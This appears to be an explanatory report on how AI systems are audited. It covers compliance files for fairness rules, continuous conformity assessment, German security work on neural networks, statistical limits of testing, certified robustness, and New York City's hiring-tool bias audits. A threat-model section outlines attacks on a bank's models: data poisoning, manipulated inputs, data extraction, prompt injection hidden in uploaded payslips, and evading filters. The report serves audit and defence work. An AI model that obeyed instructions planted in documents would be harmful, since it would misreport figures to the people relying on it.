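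OSCAL had no standard fields for matters such as a fairness metric or a stage of training, so the researchers added 16 properties. The table groups them and shows the entries in a published example, a rule about sex and credit:

| Purpose | Properties | Entries in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Define the measurement | Metric, comparison operator, threshold | Disparate impact, at least, 0.8 |
| Say when, how and on what to measure | Lifecycle phase, evaluation method, evaluation window, target type | Training phase |
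| Set the consequence of failure | Severity, enforcement mode | High, block |
| Link the rule to its origin | Risk, treatment, policy, objective | Risk R-042, treatment T-017 |
| Justify the limit | Threshold justification, risk-acceptance criteria, record of stakeholder consultation | The US "four-fifths rule" of 1978; a ratio of at least 0.80 after mitigation |

"Disparate impact" here means the ratio between two groups' rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment regulators, a group's selection rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

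The links make the file part of a system model. If the ratio were 0.65, an auditor could trace it to the planned treatment (giving some training examples more weight), then to the risk (discrimination in credit approval), the bank's objective and the policy behind it. The properties that justify the limit also address a weakness of the vehicle case, whose published entries gave neither thresholds nor reasons for them.

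### One rule through a training run

The software has a policy layer that holds the rules, an evidence layer that records what happens during training, and an enforcement layer that calculates each metric and reacts to the result. The researchers tried it on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records, each with 20 features, and trained a simple statistical model to separate good credit risks from bad ones.

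One of their five rules required the ratio between age groups to exceed 0.50 before training. A compliance officer writes such a rule in a policy file, and the developers store the file with the source code so that any later change leaves a trace. A developer then adds two short commands around the training program. When the program runs, seven probes record, among other things, which library functions it calls, which software packages and hardware it uses, and the cryptographic fingerprints of the data and the finished weights.

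The enforcement layer looks up the metric in a library of 104 functions, calculates it from the data and compares it with the threshold. The age ratio was 0.286, so the rule failed. The software stores the value as an "observation" and the failure as a "finding". It opens a risk entry with the metric, the value, the threshold and the groups affected, and it adds an item to the plan of action. In "monitor" mode the software would do no more than log the failure. In "warn" mode it would also send an alert, and in "block" mode it would stop the training. The researchers evidently let the training continue, because they also report results for the finished scorer:

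| Stage | Check | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Size of the smaller class relative to the larger | 0.429 | Minimum 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Ratio between the sexes | 0.818 | Minimum 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Ratio between age groups | 0.286 | Minimum 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | Minimum 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Difference between the sexes in the scorer's decisions | 0.012 | Maximum 0.10 | Pass |

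The reported ratio between the sexes, 0.818, is doubtful. The researchers give underlying rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, but the ratio of these is 0.787, which would fail the four-fifths rule that the table shows as passed. The rule compares favourable outcomes, yet these rates match the shares of women and men who were *bad* credit risks in the dataset, which contains 700 good risks and 300 bad ones. The shares who were good risks are 64.84% and 72.32%, which gives a ratio of about 0.90 and a clear pass. The same data can therefore pass or fail depending on which outcome the program counts, and neither calculation produces 0.818.

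The researchers weighted the training examples to reduce the difference between the sexes in the scorer's decisions. Each weight is the share of the data that the example's combination of sex and credit risk would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual share. For example, women make up 31% of the full dataset and bad risks 30%, so women who were bad risks would make up 9.3% if the two were unrelated. They make up 10.9%, so each gets a weight of 0.85, while women who were good risks get 1.08. With these weights, the scorer's decisions differed between the sexes by 1.2 percentage points. The researchers don't give the difference without the weights, so it is unclear how much they helped.

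The limits are also open to question. Since 70% of the people in the dataset were good risks, a program that approved everyone would have an accuracy of 0.70, exactly the limit, and show no difference between men and women. Neither check after training concerned age, although the age rule had failed. The results file for the finished scorer contains two satisfied findings and no risks, so an auditor would learn of the age problem only from the earlier results or the open item in the plan of action.

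### The medical system and the cost

In the second test, the researchers used a model that someone else had trained, as a hospital might. The model outlines 105 anatomical structures in whole-body 3D CT scans. The researchers wrote rules for three metrics and applied the rules separately to patients of different ages and sexes. The *Dice coefficient* measures how well the model's outline overlaps with a reference outline. It is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two outlines. If each outline covers 100 points of the scan and they share 80, the coefficient is 0.8. *Sensitivity* is the share of an organ's points that the model finds, and *specificity* is the share of the other points that it correctly leaves out.

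The software produced 37 results, along with fingerprints of the weights and a list of the main software packages and 47 others they depend on. The test shows that the same software can record evidence from a very different kind of model. But the researchers published no values for the three metrics, so the test doesn't show whether this model outlines organs well or works equally well for men and women.

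There is also little information about cost. The credit run used four processors and at most 2.1 gigabytes of memory, and emitted an estimated 2 grams of carbon dioxide. These figures cover the whole run, and the researchers report no comparison with a run without the probes. They also give no estimate of the staff time needed to write the rules, which is probably the larger expense. They cite savings of 40–70% from compliance software in general, but did not measure savings from their own. Cilla Ugarte's company maintains the software, though anyone can inspect the code.

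Of the six conditions for a verifiable claim, this approach helps most with identity, because the fingerprints tie each result to particular data and weights. It also helps with execution, since software, not an employee, copies the result into the record. It does not yet address deployment or currency, because it covers only the period before release, and a version that monitors a live system is still only an idea. The files satisfy the official OSCAL format, but the format check only establishes that software can read a value, so a wrong ratio would also pass. No auditor took part in either test, so it is unknown whether the files make an audit faster or more accurate.

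### Approvals, outdated evidence and audit questions

Many requirements need evidence that no metric can supply, such as a manager's approval or a record of why the bank collects a piece of data. *Operationally Audit-Ready Dual-Flow Compliance Pipelines for Conformance Matrices* (Goncalves and Correia, 2026) proposes a structure that covers these requirements too. A *conformance matrix* connects each legal requirement to an objective, a control that achieves it, a specification of the evidence needed, and the evidence from a particular run. At set points, called gates, a person or program compares the evidence with the specification and records a decision with its reasons.

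For instance, data protection law requires an organisation to limit the personal data it uses. In the matrix, the objective is to justify every data field. The evidence consists of a description of the dataset, a record of how it was processed, a dated fingerprint, and a reviewer's signature. If the signature is missing, the control is marked "incomplete" rather than "fail", and the gate can stop the dataset from going to training.

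The matrix also records which run produced each item of evidence, so the system can mark the item as stale when a new run replaces the data or the model. After the bank's quarterly retraining, last quarter's bias test would stay in the archive but would not support the release of the new scorer. An auditor could then check which controls lack valid evidence for the version in use, or what changed between two approved versions.

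The matrix uses *ontologies*, formal vocabularies that define terms and the relations between them, so that such queries work across departments and laws. Otherwise, one team may record a "risk" and another a "harm" without anyone noticing that they mean the same thing. Goncalves and Correia also want the interpretive assumptions behind each requirement recorded, and the OSCAL files give the least detail about these. They evaluated the matrix only conceptually, by checking that its structure could represent the answers to a list of typical audit questions. They did not measure whether it saves auditors time.

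Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues had already started from the auditor's questions in *AuditMAI* (2024), where they defined auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions about an AI system. They drew on two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract information from environmental permits, and the system's operators wanted to know how its average confidence changed over time. In the other, small companies shared health data on a common platform, and an auditor might ask whether the platform had checked patients' consent before a study.

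Waltersdorfer and colleagues accepted from earlier research that recording everything is seldom feasible or even sensible, partly because of privacy. In their own projects, the people asking the questions were not always experts in machine learning, so those people needed ready-made queries. AuditMAI, their plan for the necessary infrastructure, covered choosing questions, setting up data collection, collecting the data, and analysing it. They had built only part of it and left its evaluation for later.

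### Repeating the assessment

Financial auditors use software to repeat some checks throughout the year. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out a similar method for AI, called CABCA. ETSI is one of the official European standards organisations, but the AI Act does not require companies to use CABCA.

A company first compiles the requirements that apply to its system. It then identifies the relevant aspects of quality and their risks, and turns them into measurable requirements, each with a metric, a threshold and a measurement frequency. The result is a system model that software can execute. Once the people concerned have approved it, software collects evidence, compares the measurements with the thresholds, reports the result and updates the system's conformity status. A new cycle can begin on a schedule, after a model update, or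 in response to an event such as a security anomaly or *data drift* (a change in the data the system receives).

One of ETSI's two invented examples concerns a program that forecasts sales for an online shop. Every day, software compares current data with the training data using the *population stability index*. The index multiplies the change in each group's share of the data by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results. The limit in the example is 0.20. When the index reaches 0.27, the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has about a week to retrain the model.

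The same check could help the bank if it began advertising to younger people. Suppose applicants under 30 made up 20% of the training data and now make up 40% of applicants. The index would be 0.2 × ln(0.4/0.2) + (−0.2) × ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.196. The scorer would stay just within the limit even though the share of young applicants had doubled, so continuous measurement catches a change like this only if somebody has set a sensible threshold.

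CABCA allows a company to assess itself, give its results to an outside auditor, or seek certification. For certification, ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that the certifier's software could renew or revoke as new evidence arrives. This would address the currency condition better than an annual visit. But in all three cases the company defines the scope, chooses the metrics, runs the measurements and supplies the evidence. An outside auditor checks these choices or formally accepts them, and if the auditor only accepts them, the frequent updates add little independence.

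In a 2023 forerunner of the method, Knoblauch and Großmann of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS proposed tamper-proof data collection and a separation of duties between those involved. ETSI's version makes the provider liable for the integrity of the evidence. This is a weaker safeguard because it works only if someone discovers the tampering. The method has also had little practical use so far. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a trial on a system that answers questions about medical images, but the researchers applied only part of the guidelines they had chosen.

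### What human assessors need

Kim and colleagues' prototype starts from people instead of software. It consists of a table of responsibilities, interview questions for everyone from managers to affected communities, a four-level scale for rating both the work process and its outcomes, and a report template. The researchers tried it on two systems, interviewing four people about a tool that labelled documents for a large company and seven about a tool that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also asked six experts what they thought of the method.

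The interviews found problems that would probably not appear in a training log. The company had built the document tool with little evidence that it was feasible, partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. One employee described "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed the tool. In the housing project, a staff member wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out.

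Assessors need freedom to adapt their questions, because some interviewees without technical training struggled to understand them and terms such as "harm" have different meanings in different fields. However, several experts worried that this flexibility would lead to inconsistent judgements. Assessors also need to start early, while a project is still easy to change and the people who made the decisions are still there. The housing tool had passed through three teams, and one participant found it hard to remember work from long ago. Automatic records could help with that, at least for decisions that someone wrote down.

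Access may be the hardest thing to secure. One expert, a lawyer at a car manufacturer, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to such an assessment. Even in the two pilots, the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews but not the part of the method that examines outcomes. The prototype lets an assessor conclude that access was inadequate, which is better than giving a favourable rating based on whatever the company chose to show.

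### Poor metrics and selected data

Every link in an audit record can be intact even when the metric it leads to is poor. In ETSI's other invented example, a program drafts replies to customers. The requirement is that no personal data appear in readable form in its replies or logs, but the threshold allows a rate of up to 0.5%. Software finds personal data in 0.3% of entries, which would be 300 out of 100,000, and reports the system as "conformant".

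ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. That is reasonable, but the rate would be the same whether the 300 entries were all false alarms or all real leaks, and it leaves out any leaks the tool misses. An auditor would have to read a sample of both flagged and unflagged entries to interpret the rate.

In a 2023 presentation, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, Knoblauch acknowledged that turning requirements into metrics can be subjective and that some aspects of quality cannot be measured. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) reports that the choice of metrics has had little systematic study even in security, where automated checks are more established. A convenient metric can also spread far beyond its original purpose. Waltersdorfer and colleagues cite a World Privacy Forum finding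 that many popular fairness tools implement the American four-fifths rule, which is unsuitable for much of the world. The OSCAL example uses that rule, which was written for employment in the United States, to support a claim about credit under European law. Its justification field names the source accurately but gives no reason why the rule should apply.

A traceable record can also be based on selective data or selective reporting. If the bank drops inconvenient applications before the software takes a fingerprint, the fingerprint will match the file even though the file is misleading. If an unfair scorer had a 10% chance of passing on each fresh sample, the bank would have an 88% chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts, and could hand over only that record. Cryptographic proofs and protected hardware can help show that a record is authentic, but not that it is the only one. To find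 what is missing, an auditor needs evidence that the bank did not prepare for the audit, such as an independent count of the applications it received that year.

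## Auditing security: the German work on neural networks and what followed

A bank that tests its scorer for bias looks for errors that arise in ordinary use, but a security auditor must also allow for people who look for errors and trigger them on purpose. In October 2021, three German organisations held a workshop in Berlin on how to audit AI systems under these conditions: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the TÜV-Verband (which represents technical inspection companies) and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022) summarises the ten talks and estimates how much of an AI system auditors could examine at the time.

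### Why neural networks resist ordinary certification

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected elements. Training adjusts its weights, often millions of them, until the outputs fit the examples. An inspector of ordinary software can trace a decision to particular lines of code and compare them with the specification. Berghoff and colleagues give three reasons why neural networks are harder to audit. First, there are too many possible inputs to test them all, since even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has more than 10^120 versions. Second, the network's behaviour depends on its training data, so an error or deliberate manipulation there can cause a fault that isn't in any line of code. Third, people can rarely interpret the network's inner structure, which makes faults and attacks hard to find and repair.

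The researchers proposed a table called the Certification Readiness Matrix to show which parts of an audit were feasible. Its rows cover the stages of a system's life, from planning and data collection through training and evaluation to operation, as well as the organisation and physical surroundings in which the system works. Its columns list seven aspects: security against attacks, safety, performance, robustness to natural variation, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell receives a score from 0 (not auditable) to 10 (fully auditable). Bias, privacy and human oversight were outside the paper's scope.

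Traceability, risk management and parts of performance scored highest because auditors can largely reuse existing methods for them. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work, and the researchers expected no breakthrough soon that would make these fully auditable. They based the scores on their experience and intuition, and warned readers not to overrate them. The combined table also makes AI systems look more auditable than they are, because each cell shows the highest score from any of the ten talks. If auditors could examine the training data of one system and the robustness of another, the table would show both as possible, even if nobody had managed both for a single system.

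The use cases were just as uneven. One talk described a lane-keeping system for cars whose control network had only 19 neurons, few enough for researchers to identify what each one contributed to a steering decision. But a conventional network turned the camera images into the signals that these neurons received. Another talk described an attack on image recognition, in which a specially designed sticker on a stop marking makes the system misread the marking and the car drives on. An auditor who understood all 19 steering neurons could still miss a weakness like this in the network that processes the images.

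The inspection company TÜV Austria tried its audit catalogue on an app for detecting skin cancer. The catalogue covers secure software development, functional requirements for machine learning, and ethics and privacy. The audit raised critical issues with personal data and biased data, and the speakers concluded that the developers had consistently applied ethical principles in the design. At the time, TÜV Austria could use the catalogue to certify only low-risk applications, and the published summary gives no detection rates. The case shows that an auditor can work through such a catalogue, but it provides little evidence that the app detects cancer reliably.

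### From principles to catalogues

BSI has since published more specific guidance. Its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) suggests methods and tools for technical tests and document reviews. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), by the security consultancy usd, describes a companion catalogue for federal government organisations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Federal Office for Information Security* lists a January 2025 guideline on deriving and evaluating AI security requirements for cars. heise online's *Data quality* describes another BSI catalogue, which covers the quality of training data.

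In July 2026, BSI released a draft of a more general framework called A5, short for AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, and took comments until August 31. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the framework's first criteria form a baseline for any AI technology or application. The audit method follows C5, BSI's catalogue for cloud services, and the international auditing standard ISAE 3000. BSI had already extended C5 to AI services in its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, which lets customers use a standardised audit in their own risk analysis.

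European standards bodies have also drawn up security requirements for AI. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, addresses risks such as manipulated training data and hidden instructions in the material that a model reads, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that an earlier ETSI specification with the same title divided 13 principles into 72 that a company can track, from secure design to the end of the system's life. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) lists a separate draft by the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act. The public enquiry on that draft ended on July 15, 2026.

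Other documents concern the auditors' own tools and procedures. *Anforderungen an KI-Prüfwerkzeuge* (Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements for AI testing tools. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026) is a draft guide for organisations that design certification schemes. On November 27, 2026, the publication *manage it* reported that TÜV organisations were bringing AI certification into regular operation (*TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*).

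### A control audited through documents

A catalogue lists the controls an auditor should look for, but the auditor can examine each one more or less thoroughly. Suppose the bank adds an assistant, a language model that reads applicants' payslips and passes their income to the scorer. The bank buys the model from a supplier, who filters harmful inputs.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) includes a control for such filters. The supplier must "validate, filter, modify or block" inputs against hostile patterns and unwanted behaviour. The guidelines give the auditor six steps:

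1. Confirm that the supplier has defined and implemented a process for checking inputs, with accurate documentation.
2. Verify that the technical filters exist and cover the relevant kinds of attack.
3. Confirm that the supplier regularly has people attack its model to find weaknesses.
4. Check that it records their findings and improves the filters in response.
5. Confirm that it monitors the filters with suitable metrics.
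6. Confirm that it reassesses and updates them.

An auditor can complete most of this by reading policies, test reports and change records. None of the steps requires the auditor to attack the model. Like the questions about the car's intrusion detector, they also set no minimum result for the filters.

However, documents can reveal problems that attack tests would miss. For secure development, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain a complete list of the models the supplier developed or changed during the audit period, compare it with training logs and deployment records, and only then choose a sample. This comparison could expose a model that the supplier left off the list, while an attack test covers only the models the auditor knows about.

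The guidelines require independent assessments at least once a year, as well as after significant changes or when new risks emerge. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* argues that document-based audits at a single point in time cannot keep pace with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Audits of filters have the same problem, because someone may find a way around a filter the day after the audit.

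### From a threat model to an audit plan

To test a control, an auditor needs to know whom it should stop. A *threat model* states what an attacker can know and do. The auditor begins with the assets worth protecting, asks who could reach each one and how they might attack it, and then chooses a test for the control that should prevent the attack. For the bank, part of the plan might look like this:

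| Asset | Attacker | Attack | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer's training data | A data supplier or an employee who can edit records | Data poisoning: false records teach the scorer a wrong pattern | Approve sources and log changes | Add marked false records to a copy of the data, then count how many the bank detects and measure the effect of the rest |
| Credit decision | An applicant | Manipulated inputs: small false changes turn a refusal into an approval | Compare answers with independent records | Search for the smallest false changes that succeed |
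| Past customers' personal data | Anyone who can question the assistant | Data extraction: questions draw out data from training | Remove personal data before training and limit queries | Train a test copy on invented customers and try to recover their details |
| Income figure | An applicant who uploads a payslip | Prompt injection: the model treats text in the document as an instruction | Separate documents from instructions and check the figure elsewhere | Upload payslips with harmless test instructions and count how often the assistant follows them |

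Before testing, the auditor also needs to set a limit for each row, such as the share of test instructions that the assistant may follow. The plan should record which attackers it leaves out, such as anyone with a copy of the scorer. Berghoff and colleagues point out that an attacker who rebuilds a model from its answers can develop attacks on the copy in private and then use them on the original. If the bank cannot rule this out, the auditor should search for manipulated inputs with full access to the scorer. The risk that someone steals the weights from the company's own computers needs a separate audit of the company.

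*Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems* (Ekeh, June 2026) describes ongoing doctoral research that starts from a reusable system model. The model distinguishes business assets, such as training data and intellectual property, from the technical assets that support them, such as the trained model, the training system and the input interface. The assessor fills in the system model from a system's documentation and calculates the share of functional and security requirements that the system meets, then analyses the threats, adds controls and repeats the calculation.

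In a trial on eight systems built on language models, each system initially met less than 40% of the security requirements. With the added controls, each met between 61% and 100%. The initial scores depend on what the developers wrote down, so a low score may reflect poor documentation or weak security. The later scores count the requirements that the added controls cover. Ekeh reports no attacks on the systems before or after the controls were added, so the increase does not show that the controls work.

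### A thousand trials without a failure

Testing raises a statistical problem. If the bank's assistant reads 1,000 payslips correctly, its true failure rate may still be above zero. When it fails on a share *p* of payslips and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

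(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/n. For 1,000 trials it is 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure. A single failure among the 1,000 would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

The calculation assumes that each trial provides new information. If the auditor made the 1,000 payslips from ten randomly chosen templates, and the assistant treats all payslips from the same template alike, the test amounts to only ten trials and the bound is 26%. The test payslips must also resemble those that the bank receives, because *p* is a failure rate for documents of a particular kind.

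An attacker deliberately breaks this last assumption. If one payslip in a million happens to contain wording that makes the assistant report the wrong income, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including one. But an applicant who discovers the wording can put it in every document and succeed every time. The bank can learn little about how hard the wording is to find from the failure rate among honest customers.

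Even an unskilled attacker can benefit from repetition. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate that sounds low for a single attempt can therefore be far too high for a system that allows repeated attempts.

Berghoff and colleagues describe the same gap in biometrics. Existing schemes limit the false acceptance rate, which is the share of impostors that a system wrongly accepts, and require defences against fakes. A system can meet both requirements and still be vulnerable to an input designed to exploit its neural network. The talk on biometrics therefore proposed adding tests of such inputs, checks that the network does not rely on irrelevant features such as the background, and requirements to protect the model from copying.

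An attack by skilled testers is better evidence, but it gives no comparable bound. If they find nothing, how much that shows depends on their skill, time, access and knowledge of the controls, so an audit report should state these. The testers should be free to change their methods as they learn, because a filter that stops every attack on a published list may fail against an attacker who rewrites one after seeing what the filter blocks.

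### A guarantee within a small radius

For some attacks, an auditor can go beyond searching for inputs that change the model's answer and prove that none exists within a stated distance of the original. This guarantee is called *certified robustness*. Randomised smoothing is a widely used method for obtaining it, and Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight bound for this method in 2019.

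In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The network labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. No change to the original image smaller than the radius R can then alter the answer:

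R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. The auditor measures the size of a change by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum.

For example, an auditor might add noise of σ = 0.5 to a photograph of a road marking whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A small first batch of noisy copies suggests the label "stop", and the network then gives that label to all of 1,000 new copies. The probability of any other label is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence, by the same formula as before, so p_A is at least 0.997. The radius is 0.25 × (2.75 + 2.75), or about 1.4. The formula is reliable here because the auditor draws the noise at random. The theorem then extends the result to changes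 that an attacker chooses.

A radius of 1.4 is small. Within it, an attacker can change every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by less than 0.4% of its range. The certificate does not cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which is a change of about 1.7, or putting a sticker on a road marking, which changes the image far more.

The certificate has other limits. It shows that the answer stays the same, but not that it is correct. It covers one image, and each further image needs its own thousand or more runs. It also applies only to the smoothed system, so a manufacturer that puts the original network in its cars gets no guarantee. More noise can extend the radius, but it makes images harder to recognise. The method does not address poisoned data or data extraction. This distance is also unsuitable for prompt injection, since adding one short sentence to a payslip may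 change the assistant's behaviour completely.

### Stating a robustness claim

A claim about robustness has to include such limits, because evidence that a camera system is robust to fog does not show that it is robust to stickers. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, published in October 2026, says that a claim should identify the system, the acceptable behaviour, the limit it must meet and the conditions of the test.

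The researchers drew their first 43 requirements from earlier studies, which they selected from 2,890 records. They then invited 1,720 people, found through GitHub and LinkedIn, to rate each requirement. They used the answers of 128 people. Of the resulting 5,504 ratings, 81.2% expressed agreement. For 41 of the 43 requirements, at least three quarters of the respondents agreed. These include stating and justifying what the audit leaves out, giving auditors suitable access, and repeating the assessment when the data, the model or the known attacks change.

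The list is a useful check on an audit plan, but the agreement is weak evidence that the requirements work. Only about 8% of those invited responded. They rated each requirement separately, whereas an auditor with a limited budget would have to choose between them. The database searches required the word "interview" or "survey", so they probably missed many purely technical papers, such as those on certified robustness. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits.

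The 44th requirement, on external components, came from comments by two respondents. Under it, auditors should also state how limited access to such components restricts their conclusion. At the bank, an auditor who cannot examine the supplier's model should therefore say so in the finding about the assistant.

### Failures between components

Two components can each pass an audit and still fail together. If the assistant correctly reports a monthly income but the scorer is designed for an annual one, both meet their specifications, yet the bank will refuse people it should accept. In aerospace, engineers carry out *system integration audits* to find such faults.

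Davis and colleagues use the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, to show what happens when integration fails. The manufacturer updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors. For their August 2026 review, they selected 58 documents from 4,259 found in six databases and their own collection.

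They found three places where integration can go wrong: between the parts of a single system, such as its data and its model; between a system and its surroundings, for example when loan officers misunderstand a score; and between AI systems, such as the bank's assistant and scorer. Audits rarely covered the last of these completely. They usually examined the supplier's model and the customer's use of it separately, and the two companies seldom worked together to trace a fault from one to the other.

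Few of the audits measured integration. Six of the 58 documents considered whether components were compatible, five whether a process or its data were complete, and four whether anyone had clear authority to oversee the system. Some audits that claimed to assess a whole system measured only the model. One audit of melanoma-recognition software, for instance, reported the model's sensitivity as evidence about the system.

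The audits also lacked much of what gives aerospace audits their authority. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. More than half did not specify who the auditor was, and nearly three quarters described internal audits. Davis and colleagues suggest that internal audits may be common because developers and managers already have the data and permissions that an outsider must ask for. The database searches ended in November 2024, before most of the newer BSI and ETSI documents appeared, so the review cannot show whether those documents have changed practice.

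Depending on a supplier can also be a risk. The review describes Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to the AI model Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. An attack test on the bank's assistant would not reveal this risk, so an auditor would have to read the supplier's contract, then switch the assistant off and check whether the bank could still process applications.

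## Auditing ethical requirements: New York City's law on hiring tools

A security test usually has a clear outcome because the attack either works or fails. People disagree much more about what makes a hiring tool fair. New York City's Local Law 144 avoids part of that disagreement by specifying which figures auditors must calculate. The city adopted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, well before the recent audit mandates for developers of the most capable AI. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

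### Which tools, and whose duty

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or rank job applicants or candidates for promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists three ways a tool can do this: the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

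Two employers could therefore use the same résumé scorer and have different duties. An employer that gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% needs an audit, but one that reverses the weights doesn't, and applicants can't see the difference. The law covers early screening as well as the final decision. But the department explains in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law does not cover searching a database for people to invite to apply, because they have not yet applied for a specific job.

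The employer or employment agency must make sure that an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. The vendor has no such duty, but it may arrange an audit for its customers to use. The city does not approve auditors, but an auditor is not independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or if they work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor.

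The employer must publish on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also state when it began using the tool. It must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out, but the rule does not require employers to offer any alternative.

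The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these duties, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. It refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who move forward in the hiring process. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 60 of 200 women and 45 of 100 men, the rates are 30% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67.

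The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, because a tool can treat women and Black applicants well on average and still disadvantage Black women.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The resulting impact ratio can differ greatly from the ratio of actual selection rates. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women. The audit need not report the ratio of these rates, 0.43.

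Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.2, has met its duty under the law and may keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Readers of these audits usually compare the ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which comes from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal agency that handles job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

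### Small groups and pooled data

The ratio of 0.67 is below 0.8, but 300 applicants are too few to rule out an underlying ratio of 0.8 or higher. If the auditor treats them as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.49 to 0.90. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, it would be about 0.61 to 0.73. The law doesn't require auditors to report such an interval.

In an example in the city's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is large enough to give a reliable ratio. Another example in the rule has only 168 applicants, so the auditor must include a group of four. In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could leave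 out a group of 1,900.

An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling can hide a disparity at one company. Suppose one employer selects 80 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.5, while the others together select 720 of 1,800 men and 720 of 1,800 women. The pooled rates are 40% for men and 38% for women, a ratio of 0.95.

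Pooling can also produce a gap that exists at no company. Suppose one employer has 900 male and 100 female applicants and selects half of each group, while another has 100 male and 900 female applicants and selects a tenth of each. Both employers select men and women at equal rates, yet the pooled rates are 46% for men and 14% for women, a ratio of 0.30. The city does not require the pooled data to come from similar jobs, so differences like these between employers are quite possible.

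An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and the city has set no requirements for that test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated scores and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. An applicant can learn little about the tool from either result. An employer could also run test data through a specially built version of the tool, whereas records of past use at least come from the version that assessed real people.

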